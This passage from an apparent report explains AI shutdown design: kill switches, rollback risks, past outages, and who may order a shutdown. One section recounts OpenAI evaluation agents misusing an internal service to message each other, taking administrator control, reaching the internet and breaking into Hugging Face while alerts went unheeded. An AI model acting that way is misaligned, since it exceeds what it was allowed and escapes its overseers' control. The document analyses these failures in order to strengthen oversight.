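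The table understates the cost of the release because it assumes that the release works immediately. If it takes half an hour, the lender bears half an hour of expected harm ($300,000), half an hour of outage ($100,000) and the risk of the release ($500,000), for a total of $900,000.

But one hour is a short time to look ahead. The lender takes the risk of the release once, while the expected harm continues for as long as the system is on. Over two hours, waiting costs $1.2 million and an immediate release costs $900,000. The release becomes the better choice if the fault would otherwise last more than an hour and a quarter. Someone who decides every hour whether to wait one more hour, and learns nothing in the meantime, will reach the same answer every time and may leave the system on all day.

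People usually learn something while they wait. If staff confirm after an hour that the alarm is real, waiting another hour would cost $3 million, so the release is clearly right. Waiting to learn more can therefore be reasonable, but an hour of investigation with the system on costs the lender an expected $600,000. If a setting could switch the system off, staff could investigate with it off for $200,000.

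A setting doesn't remove every reason to wait. If the person on duty feels only a quarter of the harm to customers but all of the outage, waiting seems to cost $150,000 and switching off $200,000, so the system stays on even with a perfect switch. That problem concerns who may order a shutdown. The outage itself can also be too expensive. If it cost $700,000 an hour, the lender would rather wait even with a switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. C is lower when an organisation has fallbacks, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for changing over.

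### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker whose trading made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, tried to stop a software fault by changing code on running servers and made it worse. The software followed fixed rules and contained no AI. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

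Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg for a new trading programme due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, to activate the new function. It began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

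On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders long after it had filled the customer's. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and an unintended short position of about $3.15 billion. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

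Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the program went on trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so flagged orders now started it there as well. This rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight. Power Peg had been harmless only while no order carried the flag, and by 1 August customers' orders were carrying it.

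The Knight case is strong evidence that an emergency change to deployed code can do more damage than the original fault, at least when staff make it before they understand the cause. It isn't evidence of reluctance to act, because Knight's staff did act but chose the wrong action. Disconnecting the program, SMARS, from the market would have stopped the losses without anyone having to find Power Peg, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight had automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but not for SMARS.

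Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If the first e-mail counts as the first usable warning, Knight took about three times as long to stop the fault as the 45 minutes usually given. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, very little compared with the trading loss.

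A similar failure occurred in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting replies that its team called "horrific". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to the team, an update to code that Grok depended on had brought deprecated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI did this before it finished removing the old code and restructuring the system, whereas Knight tried to repair its program while it was still trading.

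### Why old code may not bring back old behaviour

Knight's rollback failed because it restored the old code but left the orders unchanged. An AI system has more parts that can become mismatched in this way. The parcel assistant's answers depend on the website's code, the prompt, the model and the documents it looks up, and these change on different days. If the laboratory updates the model on Tuesday and the parcel company restores last week's website on Wednesday, customers get last week's code with this week's model, a combination nobody has tested.

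Pan's blog post for engineers, *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy*, describes several faults that arise outside the company's code. A provider may change a model's weights without changing its name, or a damaged file may corrupt the index that the assistant searches. The company then has no change of its own to undo. Ordinary monitoring may also show no problem, because the software still returns replies on time and only their content is wrong. Pan doesn't show how often this happens.

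Anthropic had a well-documented case of overlapping changes in spring 2026, in its programming assistant Claude Code. Users complained that the assistant had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | 4 March | 7 April |
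| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, which a bug repeated at every turn | 26 March | 10 April |
| A prompt instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one general decline. Reverting one change left the others in place. A user whose session had the deletion bug would still have found the assistant forgetful after 7 April, and could reasonably have concluded that restoring the old reasoning level had not helped. Customers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected, so going back to an older model would not have fixed the problem.

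Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The prompt instruction was only two sentences long, but Anthropic removed it in a numbered software release. It did so as soon as a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance, so packaging the change in a release probably added little delay. None of these faults was dangerous. If one were, needing a week to diagnose it would be a strong reason to switch the assistant off before looking for the cause.

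Rolling back an AI system requires restoring more than its code. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that may cover the earlier configuration, tool and interface versions, feature flags (settings that turn functions on or off) and request routing. If the system keeps a memory between sessions, engineers may also need a copy of that memory saved before the change.

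Even a complete restoration doesn't undo what the system has already done. If the parcel assistant has booked 300 deliveries to wrong addresses, somebody has to cancel each one, and some of the vans will already have left. The same work recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling a new version and putting stricter controls on them.

Switching the assistant off is easier than rolling it back, because it only requires stopping the calls to the model, while a rollback works only if all the restored parts are compatible. The wrong bookings still need cancelling, but the assistant makes no new ones.

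### A rule that nothing may block the shutdown

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats a blocked rollback or shutdown as a hazard in its own right. The researchers used a method from safety engineering in which analysts list the losses they want to avoid, then the states of the system that could lead to those losses, and finally rules for staying out of those states. They applied it to an AI coding agent at work inside a generic AI company, and wrote three constraints for this hazard:

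- SC-8a: the deployment must not create technical or operational dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any point during operation.
- SC-8b: if such a dependency exists anyway, the organisation must detect it and restore the ability to roll back or shut down before the AI system may continue with actions that affect safety.
- SC-8c: if the blocked shutdown has already led to losses, the organisation must stop or isolate the system by other means, such as terminating it at the infrastructure level, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials. It must then deal with the consequences, and remove the dependency before it redeploys the system.

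SC-8a applies "at any point during operation", which includes release freezes and the weeks when a build is broken without anyone knowing. If a release is the only way to remove the parcel assistant, the assistant breaches the rule whenever the company cannot make that release, even if the assistant never misbehaves. The rule also covers "operational" dependencies, and a company has arguably created one if it has dismissed the customer service staff who were its fallback.

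SC-8b requires the system to stop its safety-relevant actions until the organisation can shut it down again, but an organisation that cannot shut the system down may not be able to stop those actions either. The rule works only if a second, independent control exists. For instance, the parcel company could revoke the credential for the booking tool, so that the assistant can keep talking but cannot make bookings while engineers repair the build. SC-8c names controls of this kind, but only for use after losses have occurred, and it would be better to have them ready from the start.

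The researchers used public documents and derived the constraints by restating the hazard as a requirement that it not happen. The constraints therefore describe what ought to be true, and provide no evidence of how often real companies fall short or how much compliance would cost. But the method produced a scenario closely matching Knight, in which a correction adds new damage because it fails to account for side effects of the original fault.

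### Teams that release many times a day

Some engineers would reply that this describes badly run software. A team that releases twenty times a day has a build that worked an hour ago, releases that contain only a few changes, and people available who know the system. For such a team, the chance that a release fails might be 1% instead of 10%. Switching off the lender's system by an immediate release would then cost $250,000, much less than the $600,000 for waiting, so the team would do it. A separate switch is also one more thing to maintain, and Knight's losses began with a reused old flag.

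This reply mostly refutes the claim that nobody will run the release, but a switch is still better because even a reliable release takes time. Pan says an ordinary rollback takes 20 to 40 minutes, but gives no source. If a release took half an hour and failed 1% of the time, the lender's expected cost would be $450,000, compared with $200,000 with a setting.

A large Google Cloud outage in June 2025 had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how long it can take to switch off faulty software. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had a "red button" for turning off the faulty part of the software. The button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the outage began, and the rollout was complete within 40 minutes. Even with a control prepared in advance, a very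 capable team needed about half an hour to deploy it everywhere after finding the cause.

Releasing the new code region by region had not caught the fault either. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, quotes Google's admission that the faulty part never ran during the rollout, because only a later policy change could trigger it. Google had also not put the new code behind a feature flag.

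Frequent releases help only with software the team can update itself. A company may release its website twenty times a day but its phone app only once a month, and customers install the new version when they like. Permissions can also block a release, because the person on duty at three in the morning may be allowed to change a setting but not to write new code and approve it alone.

The parcel assistant sends four abusive replies an hour, so a half-hour release would let through about two more than an instant switch would. A team that releases all day could reasonably accept that. At Knight's average rate of loss, a half-hour delay would cost more than $300 million.

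## Off switches that work without a deployment, and how they fail

If the parcel company builds an off switch before launch, it can turn the system off without waiting the half-hour that even a reliable release takes. Engineers usually call this a kill switch, and most are a value that the running software looks up. How well one works depends on where and how often the software checks the value, and what it does when the value is "off".

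### How one request meets the switch

Suppose the company's engineers give the assistant a setting called "mode", which is either "live" or "off". They keep it in a small settings service, and every web server fetches a fresh copy every ten seconds. A customer then asks where her parcel is:

1. The web server receives the question and reads its copy of the setting.
2. If the mode is "live", the server adds the prompt and sends the request to a gateway, a program that routes requests to models.
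3. The gateway checks the company's key, checks that the company may use the model named in the request, and forwards the request to the laboratory's endpoint.
4. The model looks up the parcel with its tracking tool and replies, and the server shows the reply in the chat window.
5. If the mode is "off", the server never contacts the gateway. It shows a prepared message with a link to the tracking page and a button for reaching staff.

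If the laboratory had closed its endpoint instead, the server would have received an error at step 3, much as Willison's script did when Fable went offline in June. If nobody had written code to handle that error, the customer might have seen an empty window.

The switch isn't quite instant. A server can hold an old copy of the setting for up to ten seconds, and a request that has already passed the check runs to its end:

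time until the last reply ≤ refresh interval + longest request

If replies take up to 20 seconds, the last one arrives within 30 seconds of the switch-off. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own, can take far longer. If an agent spends 40 minutes on one request and the software reads the setting only at the start, the agent can keep booking deliveries for 40 minutes after someone switches it off. Reading the setting before every tool call cuts this delay to about the length of one step.

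TianPan.co's *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, a blog post for engineers, proposes three settings between "live" and "off". "Degrade" sends requests to a smaller model with a longer record of stability, "abstain" makes the feature decline more often, and "static" shows prepared text or the original document. The post recommends choosing these fallbacks at the design stage, so that nobody has to invent one during an incident. Each protects against different faults. "Degrade" helps little if the prompt is at fault, because the smaller model probably gets the same prompt, while "static" avoids that problem because it doesn't call a model.

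### Six places to stop a running system

The setting in the application is the switch closest to the customer. Other switches are further along the request's path, and different organisations control them. The speeds below are what common designs allow, not measurements.

| Place | How fast it acts | What it leaves running | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting in the application | Seconds, plus the longest request in progress | The model, and any software that calls it without reading the setting | The deployer |
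| Gateway | From the next request | The application, which gets an error or a different model, and any software that bypasses the gateway | Whoever runs the gateway: the deployer, the provider or a cloud company |
| Model endpoint | Seconds to more than an hour, depending on how the change spreads | The provider's other models, resold copies and downloaded copies | The provider, and each reseller for its own endpoint |
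| An agent's credentials and tools | The next time a tool checks the credential; temporary passes may work until they expire | The model, which can still talk, and the effects of anything it has already done | Whoever runs the tool, often the deployer |
| One customer's access | From that customer's next request | The service for everyone else | The provider or reseller |
| Computing capacity | Minutes, if someone can reach the machines | Copies on other machines | Whoever owns the machines, and often whoever rents them |

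The table lists resellers separately because a provider may have to rely on them to disable a model, as Anthropic evidently relied on Amazon in the June suspension of Fable. According to an Amazon notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access to the two models "for all users in all regions". Amazon's customers kept access to other models, including Opus 4.8, so Amazon could disable models individually. A provider that has closed its own endpoint still needs to know whom to contact at each reseller.

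The switches near the top of the table work only on requests that pass through them. Casalboni (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch you actually need*, concedes that a feature flag would not have stopped the OpenAI model that left its test environment in July 2026. He works for Unleash, which sells feature-flag software, so the admission goes against his commercial interest. To stop a model acting outside its intended path, staff would need to cut network connections, revoke credentials or stop the machines. A flag better suits his other example, an agent that starts issuing refunds nobody intended, provided the refund software checks the flag.

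*Beyond Training* describes four documented procedures as an "off-switch", and they would act at three of these places. Providers would normally slow requests at the gateway, suspend a single customer's access, and close endpoints when they deprecate a version or terminate the platform. The paper rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, based on evidence from four vendors, and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. That rating doesn't mean the controls are complete or would withstand an opponent. They hold up only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities, and none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

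Further training can also remove controls built into a model, while controls on the platform around it may survive. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The work also discusses proposals for cloud companies to enforce rules on AI developers, which would give an outside company the controls in the last row of the table. That company could act even if the provider refused, but it may be unable to stop one model without stopping everything else on the same machines.

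### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025: a missing flag

The best-documented failures of switches come from ordinary software. In the outages at Google Cloud, Cloudflare and Facebook, none of the companies was trying to stop a misbehaving AI model, but AI services rely on the same kinds of settings and networks. Google's list of products affected by the 12 June 2025 outage includes the programming interface for its Gemini models (Google, 2025).

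*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by the Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full report on the fault. A Google program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields was added and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

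Google had an off switch for the faulty checks, but this "red button" didn't reach every region until 40 minutes into the incident. The checks had no feature flag, which would have kept them off by default while engineers turned them on region by region, starting with Google's own projects. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, describes this combination as puzzling because engineers usually build red buttons on top of feature flags.

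Google claims in its report that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, the test environment that engineers use before release, but the faulty code ran only when a policy triggered it, so a test would have had to include such a policy. A flag that each server read while running might still have let engineers turn the checks off faster than the red button did, although a server that crashes as it starts may never read its flags.

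Service was still disrupted after the button had reached every region, because copies of Service Control in Google's largest regions restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. One region took about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud. A parcel company that lost its monitoring this way might not know whether its assistant was on or off.

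Google promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. This makes it much more likely that a switch exists when someone needs it. It also creates many more switches, each adding a code path that somebody has to test.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025: a switch that set off a fault

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Its firewall checks each request against rules, each of which has an action such as "block" or "log". A less common action, "execute", runs another set of rules. On 5 December, engineers were increasing the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool did not support the larger size, and they didn't need it at the time, so they turned it off with their kill switch.

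The tool ran through an "execute" rule, and nobody had ever used the kill switch on one of those. The switch worked, and the firewall skipped the rule. But the code that then gathered the results of all the rules was written as if every "execute" rule had produced some. It failed when it tried to read the missing results, and the servers returned errors instead of web pages. The faulty code had been there for many years.

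The outage affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal reached the whole network by 09:12. They spent most of the 25 minutes finding out what was wrong and deciding what to undo.

Cloudflare's engineers had used the kill switch successfully several times before, and this time they followed their written procedure. Neither helped, because they had only used the switch on other kinds of rule. The parcel assistant could easily have the same flaw. If the website records the length of every reply, the recording code may crash when the assistant is off and there is no reply to measure, taking the tracking page down with it. Engineers can test for this by switching the assistant off on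 a quiet morning.

The incident isn't a good argument for having fewer switches, though. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still favours kill switches, arguing that systems will always eventually behave in unexpected ways and that engineers then need as many controls as possible. Cloudflare's earlier successes with the switch support that view. Cloudflare's timeline also shows the value of a fast control, since the fault lasted only another minute once the engineers knew what to undo.

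### Facebook, 4 October 2021: repair tools behind the failure

An off switch is useless if the people who need it can't reach it. Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network called the backbone. According to Facebook (2021), someone issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the backbone's capacity, and it disconnected every data centre instead. Facebook had a tool for blocking dangerous commands, but a bug in it let this one through.

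An automatic safety measure then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers hold the addresses that let the rest of the internet find its services. Each server is designed to stop announcing itself if it cannot reach the data centres, because its own connection may be faulty. This is sensible when one location has a problem, since traffic can go elsewhere. On 4 October every location lost its connection, so all the name servers stopped announcing themselves, and nobody outside could find Facebook even though the servers were still running.

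The engineers could not connect to the data centres through either the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate also depended on the unreachable name servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where the locks, access procedures and tamper-resistant equipment that protected the machines from intruders slowed them down.

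The parcel company could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the assistant's settings page sits behind the company's single login system and that system fails, the person on duty cannot use the page to turn the assistant off. Revoking the assistant's credential on the laboratory's website, using a separate account, would still work. The company would have to check that nothing the separate account needs is on the failed system, such as the e-mail address that receives its login codes.

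Facebook also had to bring its services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Experience from earlier drills helped Facebook manage the process. Google's overloaded database is a reason to restore service gradually after any large shutdown, including one of a popular AI model.

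### Deleting the switch in a clean-up

A post on TianPan.co gives a hypothetical example of a deleted off switch, though no published post-mortem describes a real one. A team launches an AI feature that summarises documents, using a flag to raise its availability from 1% of users to 100% over two weeks. At the end of the quarter, an automated tool that looks for old flags proposes deleting this one, and an engineer approves. Six weeks later the provider changes the model, the feature starts inventing clauses in legal documents, and the person on duty finds that only a new release can stop it.

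Everyone in the scenario behaves reasonably, since old flags do cause trouble, as happened when Knight Capital reused one. The mistake is to treat a launch flag and an off switch as the same thing because both are yes-or-no settings. A launch flag is no longer needed once every user has the feature, but an off switch is needed for as long as the feature runs, because the provider can change the model at any time. TianPan.co suggests giving the two separate names and owners, and marking the switch as permanent so that the clean-up tool skips it.

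The scenario is plausible, but few companies would publicise a case in which an engineer deleted some unused code and nothing happened for weeks. Without reported cases, nobody can tell how common it is. A team can check whether it is exposed in a few minutes by searching for the setting that turns its AI feature off.

### Claude Fable 5, 17 July 2026: a model that vanished by mistake

Sixteen days after Fable returned from its June suspension, many users lost it again, this time because of a billing error. Banerjee's *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?* reports that users found Fable missing from Claude Code, and that when they selected it they got a message that they needed usage credits. At the peak, more than 400 people had reported the problem on Downdetector, a website that collects outage complaints.

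Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, shows that the company began investigating at 18:32 UTC and announced a fix 16 minutes later, at 18:48. Anthropic had removed what it called an "erroneous requirement for usage credits". It closed the incident at 19:43, after 71 minutes. Some users had presumably lost access before the 18:32 notice, and some had to restart their applications after the fix to get Fable back, so the interruption may well have lasted half an hour for an individual user.

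A billing rule had the same effect as an off switch for the users it wrongly blocked from Fable, though nobody had decided to disable the model. Quotas, billing rules and expiring keys can all block requests, and a company that lists only the controls it calls off switches will overlook them. Ordinary software can also be disabled by accident. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google Cloud mistakenly disabled a feature flag, which caused problems with its virtual machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes (Google Cloud, 2025).

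### Coarse and fine switches

An off switch can be coarse, stopping a whole model or every assistant on a website, or fine, stopping one tool, customer or type of request. Coarse switches are simpler to build and understand, but using one causes more disruption. A fine switch causes less, but the person on duty has to pick the right one, and it has to cover the whole fault.

Suppose the parcel assistant starts booking deliveries to wrong addresses. Switching off the assistant sends 200 chats an hour to staff, which costs $1,000 at $5 a chat. Revoking the booking tool's credential sends only the 20 chats that involve a booking, which costs $100. But there is a 15% chance that the credential is not the only way to book, perhaps because an engineer once set up a second one, and in that case the fault continues. Over one hour, the fine switch is the better choice when

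C(fine) + m × H < C(coarse)

where C is the cost of using each switch, m the chance that the fine switch misses the fault, and H the harm per hour if it does. With these invented figures, the fine switch is better as long as H is below $6,000. Twenty wrong bookings an hour at $30 each come to $600, so the company should revoke the credential. If the assistant were giving customers' home addresses to strangers, and the company put that harm at $20,000 an hour, a fine switch with the same chance of missing would have an expected cost of $3,100. Switching off the whole assistant for $1,000 would be much better. The calculation assumes that both switches exist, whereas in June Anthropic had only the coarse one for Fable.

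Fine-grained switches also multiply the combinations that engineers should test. Ten independent yes-or-no settings have 1,024 possible combinations, and few teams will test them all. Cloudflare's outage required a kill switch on an "execute" rule, and it affected only customers who used both the older version of its traffic-handling software and the company's managed set of rules.

Faults in fine controls may also be harder to notice. On 20 July, three days after Fable's disappearance, Anthropic again asked users for usage credits by mistake, but this time only some Claude Code users on its Max subscription. IsDown's *Fable 5 requiring usage credits on Max plans* (2026) classes this as a minor incident that lasted about 8 hours. The larger fault had a fix within 16 minutes of the first notice. Two cases are weak evidence, and the second fault may have been harder to repair, but a problem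 that affects fewer people produces fewer complaints.

The parcel company can reasonably build two switches, one for the whole assistant and one for the booking tool. If the person on duty doesn't yet know where a serious fault lies, it is best to switch off the whole assistant, investigate, and then restore the parts that work.

### The switch as a target and a single point of failure

Security engineers object that a central off switch creates a new danger. An intruder who gains control of it can shut down every service that depends on it. Intruders can also keep a harmful system running by blocking the switch or turning the system back on. Even without an intruder, one mistake can affect all the dependent services at once.

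Cloudflare's experience supports the point about mistakes. Its kill switch was controlled through a global configuration system that sends every change to the whole network within seconds, with no gradual rollout. The company was already reviewing that system because of an outage on 18 November. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces that outage to a change in a database's permissions. According to Casalboni, Cloudflare responded by promising more global kill switches, whose risks became clear less than three weeks later.

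The usual remedy is to spread changes in stages and check each stage before starting the next. Cloudflare intends to do this for configuration as well as software, under a programme it announced on 19 December called "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare, 2025). But staging makes the switch slower. On 5 December, automated alerts took about three minutes to trigger an incident declaration, so a first stage would have had to last roughly that long to catch the fault. For the parcel assistant, three more minutes mean at most one more abusive reply. At Knight Capital's rate of loss, they would cost about $30 million. An organisation whose system can lose money that quickly might therefore test its emergency switch in stages beforehand, then let it act everywhere at once when it is needed.

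Engineers also have to decide what the software does when it cannot read the switch. A system that "fails open" keeps working, and one that "fails closed" stops. Google and Cloudflare both plan to make more of their checks fail open, so that a broken check no longer blocks all traffic. That is reasonable for a quota check, but if staff have switched off an AI system, failing open could turn it back on whenever a server restarts and cannot reach the settings service. A safer design saves the last known value on each server and treats a missing value as "off". This causes an occasional unnecessary outage, which is acceptable if the company has a good fallback.

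A second switch protects against both intruders and faults, but only if it is independent of the first. Suppose each switch independently fails one time in 20, so that both fail together one time in 400. If there is also a one-in-50 chance that a single cause, such as a failed network, disables them both, the chance that neither works rises to about one in 45. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so a third switch on the same network would add almost no protection. Facebook's normal and emergency connections failed on the same day, so its staff had to travel to the machines.

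Restricting access to the switch keeps intruders out but can also delay the people meant to use it. Facebook considered its strict security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. An off switch can be set up so that one person on duty can turn the system off, but turning it on again requires a second person's approval. An intruder could still cause an unnecessary shutdown. With the parcel assistant, that would mean longer queues for the customer service staff. In a hospital where staff can no longer do the work without the system, the shutdown could be the harm the intruder wants, so the hospital would need stricter controls on turning it off as well.

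## Who may order a shutdown, and why they hesitate

The person on duty at the parcel company needs to be able to switch the assistant off, have permission to do it, and be willing to. She can lack any one of these while having the other two. She is unable to do it if she doesn't have the password for the settings page, and she lacks permission if company rules reserve the decision for the head of customer service. Even with both the password and permission, she may wait for more complaints if a colleague got into trouble last year over an unnecessary shutdown.

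OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts the inability to shut a model down reliably as a loss of control. A model that staff are not allowed to switch off, or are unwilling to, is no better for the people it harms. Engineers can build a missing switch, and a manager can grant permission in a one-page memo, but staff will stay reluctant as long as they expect to suffer for shutting down a model that turns out to have been harmless.

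### Four ways to assign the decision

An organisation can give the shutdown decision to an executive, a committee or the engineer on duty, or it can have software stop the system when a measurement crosses a limit. The delays below are rough estimates for an ordinary company.

| Who or what decides | Delay it adds | Mistakes it invites |
|---|---|---|
| An executive | Minutes to hours, mostly spent reaching and briefing one person | Deciding from a summary that leaves out the worrying detail; giving too much weight to lost revenue |
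| A committee | Hours to days, depending on when enough members can meet | Waiting for complete evidence; each member relying on another to object |
| The engineer on duty | Minutes | Misjudging how serious the fault is; stopping something that others depend on; holding back for fear of blame |
| Software with a preset limit | Seconds to minutes | Stopping for harmless events; missing whatever it doesn't measure; staff assuming that it will act |

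Some decisions need an executive. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable, Dario Amodei had to phone a cabinet member to find out what the order meant, and no engineer on a night shift could have done that. But requiring an executive's approval to shut down a swearing chatbot mostly adds delay. The parcel company's shutdown took 165 minutes, and two hours of that were spent finding a manager willing to decide.

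Committees are better at decisions that can wait. According to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay the release of a new model until it meets certain safety criteria. The committee can take a week to decide because nobody loses a service they already have. But a faulty system that is already running keeps doing harm while a committee deliberates. A committee could still set the limits beforehand and approve the restart afterwards, when haste is the main danger.

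An organisation can also decide who may order a shutdown according to how much it would stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The parcel company could let anyone in customer service switch off the booking tool, and the engineer on duty switch off the whole assistant.

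Software is the fastest of the four, but it needs something clear to measure. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) reports that US Senator John Kennedy has compared his proposal for an AI emergency stop to the cord on a jet ski, which cuts the engine when the rider falls off. The cord works well because a fall is unmistakable and the engine is quick to restart. Few faults in AI systems are that clear. The parcel company could have its assistant switch itself off after two replies containing words from a list of insults, but a booking to the wrong address would be harder to detect because it looks like any other booking.

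### OpenAI's alerts of 27 June to 7 July 2026

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026, 22 days before the alert that led to a shutdown, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research network. Responders traced it to AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were misusing an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

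The agents kept going until the service failed under the load late on 4 July. The next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, and only then took it offline. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. By early 8 July agents had reached the public internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

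OpenAI was probably able to stop the run in June, since it began stopping runs of the same evaluation within hours of the alert on 19 July. It is less clear whether the on-call staff had permission to stop it, because "advised" could mean somebody else made the decision. They evidently saw no need to stop. Fear of upsetting customers can't explain this, because no customers were using these models.

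Knowledge of the problem also did not reach the leaders who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed the message exchange, and some unauthorised internet access, a month before the June alert. The responders of 27 June also knew about the messages. According to OpenAI, however, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board during the repairs of 5 and 6 July. If only those leaders could have ordered a stop, the decision would have been left to people who lacked the most important fact. Giving the on-call staff full authority might not have helped either, since they knew about the messages and did not think them serious enough.

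The restart on 7 July probably mattered more than the decision of 27 June. Stopping one run in June would have achieved little if OpenAI had started another a few days later without understanding the problem any better. The company now plans to specify who approves restoring a system as well as who may pause it.

People can easily judge on-call staff too harshly, because an alert that preceded a disaster looks obvious afterwards. A fair judgement would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

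### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI introduced a different rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The paper describes monitoring software that examines what the company's models do and, where available, their written reasoning. The software is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it calls the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

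The monitoring covers trial-and-error training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. The two half-hours can run back to back, so an activity could continue for about an hour after the software first detects it, even if everyone follows the rule.

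Under the new rule, a responder needs a reason to let the run continue, whereas on 27 June a responder needed a reason to stop it. The change matters for alarms that staff still can't explain after half an hour, because clear evidence leads to the same decision either way.

Under the rule's wording, responders must show that the alarm is false, which is harder than deciding that the activity doesn't matter. The June alarm was true, because the agents were misusing the service. If the software had given it the highest priority, the rule would have required a pause even though the staff thought the run could safely continue.

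The rule also changes who has to defend a mistake. An engineer who pauses a harmless run has followed the rule, while one who leaves a dangerous run going has to explain how she established that the alarm was false. This weakens the third step of the argument for leaving a system on, that only the person who acts takes the blame.

OpenAI gives customers similar advice about deployed agents. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* tells users to leave a task stopped if a precautionary check has paused it and they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. It adds that a pause doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. Customers usually know better than engineers what an agent was supposed to do, though they may know less about what it has been doing.

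OpenAI eventually wants to take people out of the most urgent decisions. Axios quotes its stated goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The Next Web (2026) reports that the company repeated to two members of Congress on 2 September that it was building automated shutdown, but that the process still depended on people. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the people it calls do not respond.

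### A week of false alarms

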